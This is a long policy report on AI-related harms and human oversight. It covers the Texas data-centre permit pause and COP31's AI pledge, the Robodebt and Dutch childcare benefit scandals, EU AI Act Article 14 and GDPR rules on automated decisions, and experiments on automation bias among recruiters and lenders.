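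On 21 September Abbott closed part of the second gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. The campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance soon noticed that some construction permits were still getting through, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that the groups also found the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of the order. Abbott's press secretary said the agency had approved no permits.

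Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on local effects, and by 16 November the agency was processing permits again. ERCOT had not yet published its findings. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

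Some reports treated this as the end of the pause on grid connections, but The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that nobody had publicly lifted it by 28 November. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and regulators were to meet a week later.

The audit did show how unreliable the queue was. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first planning study. The 204 projects it provisionally placed in the top tier would alone need 66 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of the state's record demand. A grid operator that knows which projects are real can avoid building power lines and gas plants for the rest.

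The pause was much weaker as a climate measure, and Abbott never presented it as one. He wanted to protect the grid and the neighbours, and he asked developers about subsidies, water, noise, ownership and their source of power, but not about emissions. A data centre with its own gas plant can run without the grid and still emit at least as much CO2 as one that draws on it.

### Bans in one city or country

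Other places had paused construction before Texas did. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers went to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, where the grid burns more coal. Amsterdam imposed a one-year halt in 2019. In Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity, the grid operator stopped offering most new connections around Dublin in about 2022, and some developers applied for gas pipelines to generate their own power. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year.

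A local ban on data centres can protect a town's water supply or give the grid time to catch up with demand. It reduces world emissions only if the company cancels the project or moves it somewhere with cleaner electricity, and Singapore's experience suggests that companies may do neither. But bans give residents bargaining power, because a company that expects a refusal may offer to pay for batteries or new wind farms.

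### What companies promised and what they reported

Several technology companies set climate goals before any government required them to. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and Google set a net-zero goal for the same year. By 2023 Google's reported emissions were 48% above their 2019 level, and Microsoft's in 2024 were about 23% above their 2020 level. Both companies named data centres as a major reason for the increase. However, Google reported that emissions from its data centres' energy use fell by 12% in 2024 while their electricity use rose by 27%.

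The significance of a fall in reported emissions depends on how they are counted. A company that contracts to buy power from a wind farm may report lower emissions, even when its data centre is drawing power from a coal-heavy grid. The IEA avoids this problem by counting the electricity that data centres physically consume. The contracts can still help cut emissions, because a developer can often finance a new wind farm only after a large customer has agreed to buy the power. But if the wind farm would have been built anyway, the contract lowers the company's reported emissions without reducing global emissions.

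Companies' climate pledges are a fair test of whether markets would curb data-centre emissions without regulation. Companies spent substantial sums on clean power although no law required it, but they kept building data centres when their climate goals conflicted with the race to build AI.

### COP31

At COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November 2026. Signatories promise to use more low-emission power for AI, to design and buy AI systems responsibly, to improve reporting of AI's environmental effects and to support its use for climate action in poorer countries, according to WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026). The pledge creates no new obligations, as EFE reported in *Los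 participantes en la COP31 suscriben una declaración* (2026).

The global pledge on AI's environmental impact opened with 80 endorsements and 271 individual commitments, according to UN News' *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). Only 11 governments had signed when the conference ended, including Brazil, Germany and South Korea but not the United States or China. Alibaba was the only big technology company on the list in Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026). A business association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta also signed, but this commits those companies to very little.

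At the launch, Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, warned against on-site gas plants. Taking fossil fuels off the grid, he said, "does not take their emissions out of the atmosphere", according to The Legal 500's *COP31* (2026). Texas had left the same gap open, and Stiell has no power to close it.

Governments at the conference then failed to agree on either of its two overarching decisions, mainly because of disputes over fossil fuels and money, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The AI pledge still stands because it did not need everyone's consent. The Paris Agreement also remains in force, so each country's climate target still covers the power stations that supply its data centres, whether or not the target mentions AI.

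### Why a human in the loop does little here

Human oversight is a way of catching errors, as when an officer rejects a false alarm or a caseworker cancels a wrong debt. A data centre's emissions come from the electricity it uses, not from errors in the AI's decisions. A person who approved every answer a chatbot gave would not change how much electricity it used. People already make all the important choices, including where to build, which fuel to burn and how much computing power to buy. They choose what seems good for their company or state, while others bear much of the harm.

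The Texas permits are a small exception. After campaigners found that permits were being approved without proper scrutiny, the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications that its staff would review. Human reviewers could enforce the order only after someone had issued it.

Permits and grid rules directly affect how data centres get and use power. A regulator can refuse an on-site gas plant, or approve it only as a backup. Under a 2025 Texas law, the grid operator can cut off large data centres in an emergency, and applicants for a grid connection must disclose whether they have requested the same power elsewhere in the state. The IEA suggests offering faster connections to data centres that agree to reduce their demand when the grid is short of power. This could avoid the need for some new power stations, since grids are built to meet the few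 hours of highest demand, but it would do less to reduce the fuel burned during the rest of the year.

A carbon price puts a charge on emissions from the fuel. At $50 a tonne, electricity from gas would cost about 2 cents more per kilowatt-hour and electricity from coal about 5 cents more. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year on gas would pay roughly $200 million a year in carbon charges. The price would probably not stop many projects, because construction can cost tens of billions. But it would give owners a reason to choose wind, solar and batteries where these cost only slightly more, and it would apply equally to power from the grid and from a private gas plant.

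The EU charges power stations for carbon through a market with a capped number of emission permits. If a new data centre in Frankfurt makes a coal plant run longer, the plant's owner must buy permits that another company then cannot use, so total emissions under the cap should rise little, if at all. Texas has no such cap, so a new gas-powered data centre there adds its emissions in full. Since the August order, the quickest way to build a data centre in Texas has been with a private gas plant.

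## Automated benefit decisions in Australia and the Netherlands

Human oversight of automated benefit decisions failed for years in Australia and the Netherlands. Benefit offices should be among the easier places for it to work, because a caseworker who notices a wrong debt can cancel it, while a human reviewer can do little about a data centre's emissions. The harm fell far short of a global catastrophe, but both cases are useful because inquiries later obtained the internal emails and legal advice. Outsiders can therefore follow how each check failed, which they cannot do for a nuclear command system.

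The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, applied rules that programmers had written rather than learning from data, as machine-learning systems do. The official inquiry called it "extremely rigid" because it would keep applying those rules until somebody changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme is still relevant to AI oversight because a reviewer of any automated decision needs the time, information and authority to reject it. Robodebt's central formula was a simple division that was easy to check, so the software's complexity does not explain why its overseers failed.

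### How averaging created false debts

Australia calculates welfare payments by the fortnight, so a person who earns nothing in one fortnight can receive the full benefit even if they earned well earlier in the year. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how Robodebt departed from this. Software compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office, and asked them to explain any difference online. If someone did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

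Suppose a waiter earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other half. In this simplified example, the first A$100 of income in a fortnight has no effect on the benefit, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. The waiter has declared everything correctly and owes nothing. The software divides the year's earnings by 26 fortnights and reaches a different answer:

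- Averaged income: 13 × A$1,500 ÷ 26 = A$750 a fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: (A$750 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$325 a fortnight
- Debt for 13 fortnights on benefits: 13 × A$325 = A$4,225

The scheme also charged a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$4,647.50. Averaging could also make a real debt look too small. If somebody had hidden a few weeks of high earnings while on benefits, averaging would spread those earnings over a whole year.

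The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew before the launch that the method was unreliable. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### The check that Australia removed

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years, but before Robodebt it treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Staff chose about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, read them, contacted the claimants and, if necessary, asked employers for more detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, and claimants now had to prove that the software was wrong. Some needed payslips that were five years old, although the department had told people on its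 website to keep them for six months.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The government hoped to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, most of it from this one. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about fifty times the rate at which staff had previously reviewed files. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how this version calculated debts and notified people of them.

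In early 2017, after a public outcry, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person back into the process but did not change the formula. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for 52% to 66% of debts. The extra step may have caught some technical errors, but staff had to follow the averaging rule and could not reject a debt on the grounds that the rule was wrong.

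### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might not comply with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, was told in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. Officials at Human Services then removed any mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal, which included an assurance that the way they assessed income would not change.

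Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her superiors in 2016 and with the head of the department in January 2017. By then newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and one reported a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. Officials first withheld the 2014 opinion and then sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In an April 2017 report, the Ombudsman criticised technical problems but accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers cited the report against their critics for the next two years.

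Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in a number of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those claimants' debts but ignored the reasoning and continued to bill everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. In August 2018 a law firm also advised, in a draft, that averaging was unlawful. Social Services paid the firm but never asked it to finalise the advice.

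Two claimants challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the case also led it to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, who advised in September that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November, after Robodebt had run for more than four years, the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It settled the second case with a court declaration that debts based only on averaging were invalid.

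### What Robodebt cost

In 2020 the Australian government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for government services, put the number of victims at 433,000, according to The New Daily (2023), while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000.

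The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which a new government had set up in 2022, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" and that officials had colluded to hide its lack of a legal basis. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

Compensation took much longer than the refunds. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), so the average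 share would be roughly A$3,800. The same report puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments by March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of six officials it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. According to its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), the NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. The royal commission had also criticised Morrison for allowing the Cabinet to be misled, but the NACC found no corrupt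 conduct by him. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026), Morrison says the NACC cleared him of that allegation.

### The Dutch risk score

The Dutch tax office pays working parents a childcare allowance in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and settles the difference later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax office held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to nothing. A family that received €10,000 but had receipts for only €900 of the €1,000 it owed the childminder could have to repay the whole €10,000, although a proportionate correction would have been far smaller. The tax office also refused many parents a normal repayment plan because it classed them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

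From 2013, the tax office used a risk-scoring model to decide which applications to check. Unlike Robodebt, the model used machine learning. It learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, scored new ones, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that having a nationality other than Dutch raised an applicant's score. Foreign parents needed lawful residence to qualify for the allowance, but a person's nationality does not show whether they have it. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

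The reviewing officials knew that the model had selected a file, but not why. They could not see that a parent's nationality had contributed to the score and discount the score for that reason. They also had no specific suspicion to check, such as an implausible number of childcare hours, so the natural response was to ask for all the paperwork. A year of childcare produces many receipts and contracts, and under the all-or-nothing rule a single gap in them could cost a family its entire childcare allowance.

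Such a review can also make a biased model look accurate. Suppose that 10% of Dutch applicants and 10% of foreign applicants make mistakes, and officials check 100 foreign files and 10 Dutch ones. They will find mistakes in about ten foreign files and one Dutch file. Anyone who looked only at these counts would conclude that the model was right to concentrate on foreigners.

Staff selected some of the victims without the model. A special fraud team investigated childminding agencies and sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's customers because it suspected the agency. Staff also singled people out by nationality. After suspicions about roughly 150 Ghanaian citizens, they requested data on about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants. It is unclear how many families came under suspicion because of a risk score and how many because of decisions like these.

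### How the Dutch scandal came out

In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, warned in an internal memo that the office had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the warning. In August, the national ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families and also recommended compensation, but the government did not pay it at the time. Going to court did little to help parents, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

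A few persistent outsiders kept the matter from being dropped. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, represented parents whose payments had stopped. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding answers from ministers. A parliamentary committee then questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts for violating basic principles of the rule of law.

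The Dutch government resigned on 15 January 2021. This was a rare case of a whole cabinet taking responsibility, but an election was already due two months later, and Mark Rutte remained prime minister after it. Prosecutors declined to bring charges against the tax office.

When the government resigned, the usual estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. More than four years after the resignation, many were still waiting for a decision on further losses, such as a home or business. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children of affected parents who had been placed in care, although its later comparison with similar families did not show that the scandal had made this more likely.

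### A missing reviewer and an uninformed one

Australia removed the human reviewer, whereas the Netherlands kept one who lacked the information needed to disagree with the system. The Dutch problem is harder to detect from outside, because an auditor who asked whether a person reviewed high-risk applications would have been told, truthfully, that one did. The next case examines the legal duties the European Union now imposes, which are intended to prevent such ineffective reviews.

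Oversight after the event failed in both countries at first, then succeeded at about the same time.

| | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Internal legal warning | Late 2014 | March 2017 |
| Ombudsman's report | April 2017, broadly accepted the system | August 2017, criticised the tax office |
| Decisive court action | November 2019, Federal Court | October 2019, Council of State |
| Main inquiry's report | July 2023 | December 2020 |

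The Australian Ombudsman had false information and the Dutch one was largely right, but neither stopped the harm because the agencies did not have to follow their recommendations. Individual appeals were weak because a department can correct one debt and leave the rest of the system running. Courts became effective when their rulings applied to the method, which took about four years in Australia and longer in the Netherlands. The inquiries came later still and stopped few wrong debts, but they established what had happened and strengthened the victims' claims for compensation.

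### Whether the software was to blame

Many people regard both scandals as failures of policy and law. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, says the machine did not fail and blames people's poor judgement about its limits. Much evidence supports this view. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done it by hand, and ministers wanted savings so badly that officials hid the legal problem. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule ruined families whether software or a fraud investigator had chosen them. In Australia, the human involvement in Tudge's manual step did little good while the formula stayed the same.

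But automation added more to the scale of the harm than the objection suggests. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 40 years to work through the mismatches that Robodebt was meant to process. Manual work had also provided an unplanned safeguard, because an officer who telephoned an employer would learn that the job had lasted only six months. The software was an amplifier, in the sense used for nuclear and climate risks. A lawful formula would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts even with full automation, but keeping manual reviews would also have greatly reduced the number of people harmed by the unlawful formula.

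Automation can also reduce this kind of error. Since late 2020, the Australian welfare agency has been able to use pay data that employers send to the tax office each payday. With this data, software can use a person's earnings for a particular fortnight instead of estimating them from an annual total.

### The reforms

The royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms. It also recommended a body to audit such systems. The government accepted all 56 recommendations fully or in principle, but on these two it promised only to consider legislation and an auditor, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation more than two years later, in *NACC’s report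 on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). Terry Carney, a former tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms give individuals better protection but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

The Netherlands changed its law in 2020 so that the tax office could reduce a repayment that was out of proportion to the mistake. The government has since opened a public register of its algorithms and given the data protection authority a role in coordinating their supervision. The most thorough remedy would be to pay childcare providers directly, which would leave parents with no advance to repay. The government planned to introduce this in 2025 but has postponed it to 2029.

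## The European Union's duty of human oversight

EU lawmakers tried to prevent uninformed reviews, like those of the Dutch childcare claims, through Article 14 of the 2024 AI Act. The article requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law that took effect six days earlier postponed it until at least December 2027.

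### What Article 14 requires

The high-risk category includes AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit assessment, policing, border control and decisions on public benefits. It also includes AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not apply to nuclear warning. It would probably not have covered Robodebt either, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch model learned from data and influenced who kept a benefit, so it would probably have qualified as high-risk.

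The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* and its text of *Article 26* set out the following steps:

1. Before selling the system, the provider designs it, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it while it is in use.
2. The provider chooses oversight measures that fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It builds them in, tells the deployer which ones to put in place, or does both.
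3. The deployer follows the instructions and assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
4. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The provider might add a screen that shows what lowered an applicant's rank and lets a recruiter restore someone the software rejected. The employer must then find a recruiter who can understand the screen and has permission to overrule the software.

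Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, and requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the resulting split of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but an employer using the system decides how many files a recruiter must clear in an hour and whether to discourage overrides. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

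The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on street cameras to a list of names. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

### The older rule on automated decisions

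Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

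The word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to leave a loophole. A bank could have software score its customers, tell a clerk to click "refuse" on every low score, and say that a person had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this loophole in December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first chance to interpret the article.

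The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

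The Court of Justice ruled that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. If only the bank's decision counted, the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The GDPR therefore prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and the Court left it to the German judges to check whether German law contained a valid one, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

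After SCHUFA, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR merely by having a clerk make the final decision from the score. But the article does little to address the quality of the clerk's judgment, so it could fail to cover a bank whose staff often overruled the score for bad reasons. Article 14 of the AI Act covers what the clerk must be able to know and do, though it doesn't itself give the customer a right to a review.

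### Why the EU postponed the duty

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the law postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

When it proposed the delay, the European Commission said its consultations had revealed problems that "could jeopardise the effective entry into application" of key provisions. The law firm CMS cites late standards and guidance, and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The missing standards are a serious problem for Article 14 in particular, because it requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but gives no measure of effectiveness. A provider therefore cannot easily tell whether a screen and a stop button are enough.

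European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's digital reform package, which included the delay, a rollback of protections. European data protection authorities worried about what the delay would mean for fundamental rights. People applying for jobs, loans or benefits will wait 16 more months for the new safeguards. The wait may be much longer in practice, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. The Omnibus clarified its terms, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Under the original Act, such systems came under the high-risk rules only after a significant change in design, although those meant for public authorities had to comply by August 2030. A provider that launches in November 2027 could therefore sell an unchanged product to private employers for years without complying.

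The delay would be easier to defend if regulators used it to decide how to test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector would confirm that the stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. In an experiment, the inspector would plant errors in the system's output and count how many the staff caught. Only the experiment could reveal that a reviewer with full formal powers to intervene was approving everything.

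### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world, including the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen relied on officials to decide when to depart from an algorithm's advice, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depend on the assumption that people can recognise when the algorithm is wrong, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research contradicts it.

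Some of his evidence comes from the police and the courts. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that advised releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more people in jail. The judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output, which many policies recommend, sometimes made people trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

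Green also sees a contradiction in asking staff to correct an algorithm that their agency adopted because it predicts better than they do. As an invented example, suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors but also overturns 10% of the correct decisions removes 50 errors and adds 90, which raises the total to 140. To reduce the total, the reviewer must wrongly overturn fewer than 50 of the 900 correct decisions, or about 5.6%. If the software gets 990 right and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, the limit drops to fewer than 5 of the 990, or about 0.5%. The calculation changes if some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly stopping a family's benefit, for example, does more harm than wrongly paying it for a month.

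Even an ineffective overseer can have political value, because their presence reassures the public and gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. He had said the system was wrong 96% of the time, yet his department had chosen to use it.

Green surveyed the policies systematically but did not statistically pool the experiments, many of which involved laypeople or American courts. The final Article 14 also addresses some of his criticisms, since the Act covers overseers' competence, authority and awareness of bias. Still, his evidence suggests that these requirements will help less than lawmakers hope.

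### Experiments with recruiters and lenders

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had each professional choose between two applicants 12 times, either to hire one or to lend to one. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would repay. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

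The researchers divided the professionals into three similarly sized groups. The first worked without AI. The second received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The third received advice from a model that used both characteristics and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants who received AI advice saw how the model had graded each characteristic, and the researchers warned the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate.

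Despite the warning, professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Professionals working without a model favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no gender preference, while those using the discriminatory one favoured men. The discriminatory model also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

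Yet the professionals often disregarded the AI's grades. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. A model that changes only a small share of decisions can still disadvantage a group overall if the changes always go against that group. An auditor who counted overrides would have found that the professionals often acted independently, and could have missed the discrimination. This experiment is a good reason not to treat frequent disagreement with an AI as a sign of meaningful oversight, as some of the guidance Green reviewed does.

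The task was artificial, since employers don't hire on the basis of 12 quick comparisons and a sum-adding test. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. This problem could be worse in a real office. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

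A University of Washington experiment in 2025 had similar results. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the researchers simulated the AI's advice to control how biased it was. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without AI or with neutral advice, but when the advice favoured one group, they favoured that group too. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

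Practice may not solve the problem either. In another experiment, people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers describe the experiment in The Parliament Magazine article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*.

### Making the institution prove its case

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, in a written report that the public or an elected body must approve. He does not want to leave the decisions to machines, and he would ban some uses however accurate the software was, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how reliable it is and how much the decision requires individual judgement.

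| | Little judgement needed | Much judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| Reliable algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, an agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it improved people's decisions. Researchers would test how well people decide with the algorithm, starting with laypeople and then moving to the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would record overrides and check them for problems such as racial disparities. Green models the approval stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's consent before using surveillance technology.

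The AI Act, as adopted, requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and to describe their plans for human oversight. They don't have to show that the oversight works or obtain public approval.

Green's proposal also has weaknesses. Small towns may not be able to afford experiments, and officials may behave differently in a laboratory than with a full caseload. Elected bodies can also approve unfair systems, especially when the people harmed are unpopular. The Dutch parliament's own inquiry into the childcare scandal blamed parliament, among other institutions.

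The main argument for keeping individual review is that an institution can test a system on thousands of cases and still be wrong about one person. A claimant whose payslips burned in a fire, for example, needs someone who can listen and make an exception. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. Green replies that a right to review puts the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it.

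Both points can be true because screening and appeal serve different purposes. A screener sees roughly the same information the machine used, and so has little basis for disagreeing with its output. A reviewer on appeal also hears from the person affected, who may know exactly what went wrong. Appeals are therefore better suited to catching errors in unusual cases, while tests before launch are better suited to catching errors that affect everyone.

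### When a human check helps

The best real-world example of human oversight in Green's review is a child-protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scored reports of possible neglect or abuse. A technical fault made some scores wrong, but staff were able to override many of them. They had other information about the families, so they did not have to judge the scores in isolation. Reviewers who see only the machine's summary lack that information.

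Whether human oversight helps also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. This suggests giving people the cases that software handles badly. A study of credit decisions by the German research institute HIIG similarly found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, although it examined how lenders work and did not test by experiment how much human judgement improved decisions.

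The most practical measure is to make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which such prompts improved joint decisions, and the West Point cadets who resisted most of the bad advice about aircraft had also answered first. In one study he cites, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants least liked the designs that best reduced overreliance. Deciding first also takes much of the time that employers buy the software to save. Article 14 does not require reviewers to do so.

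## Inequality between countries and between workers

A recruiter who decides before seeing the software's ranking may accept an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. This doesn't help applicants if the employer uses AI instead of hiring, or if they live in a country where few people can use AI. Much of the inequality that researchers expect from AI arises in these ways, without a mistaken decision that a reviewer could correct.

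### Whether inequality belongs among catastrophic risks

Some people count inequality as a catastrophe because poverty causes deaths. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, most of them in poorer countries and often from causes that rich countries prevent or treat. That toll exceeds Chin's threshold of several million deaths. But inequality can grow without anyone becoming poorer. If AI doubled incomes in California and left those in Malawi unchanged, the gap would widen but no more children would die. The argument from deaths applies only if AI makes poor people poorer or slows an improvement they would otherwise have had.

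RAND's list of six hazards does not include inequality. There are reasons to omit it. Inequality does not begin at a particular moment, and a government can reduce it later through taxes and spending, whereas no government can undo a nuclear war.
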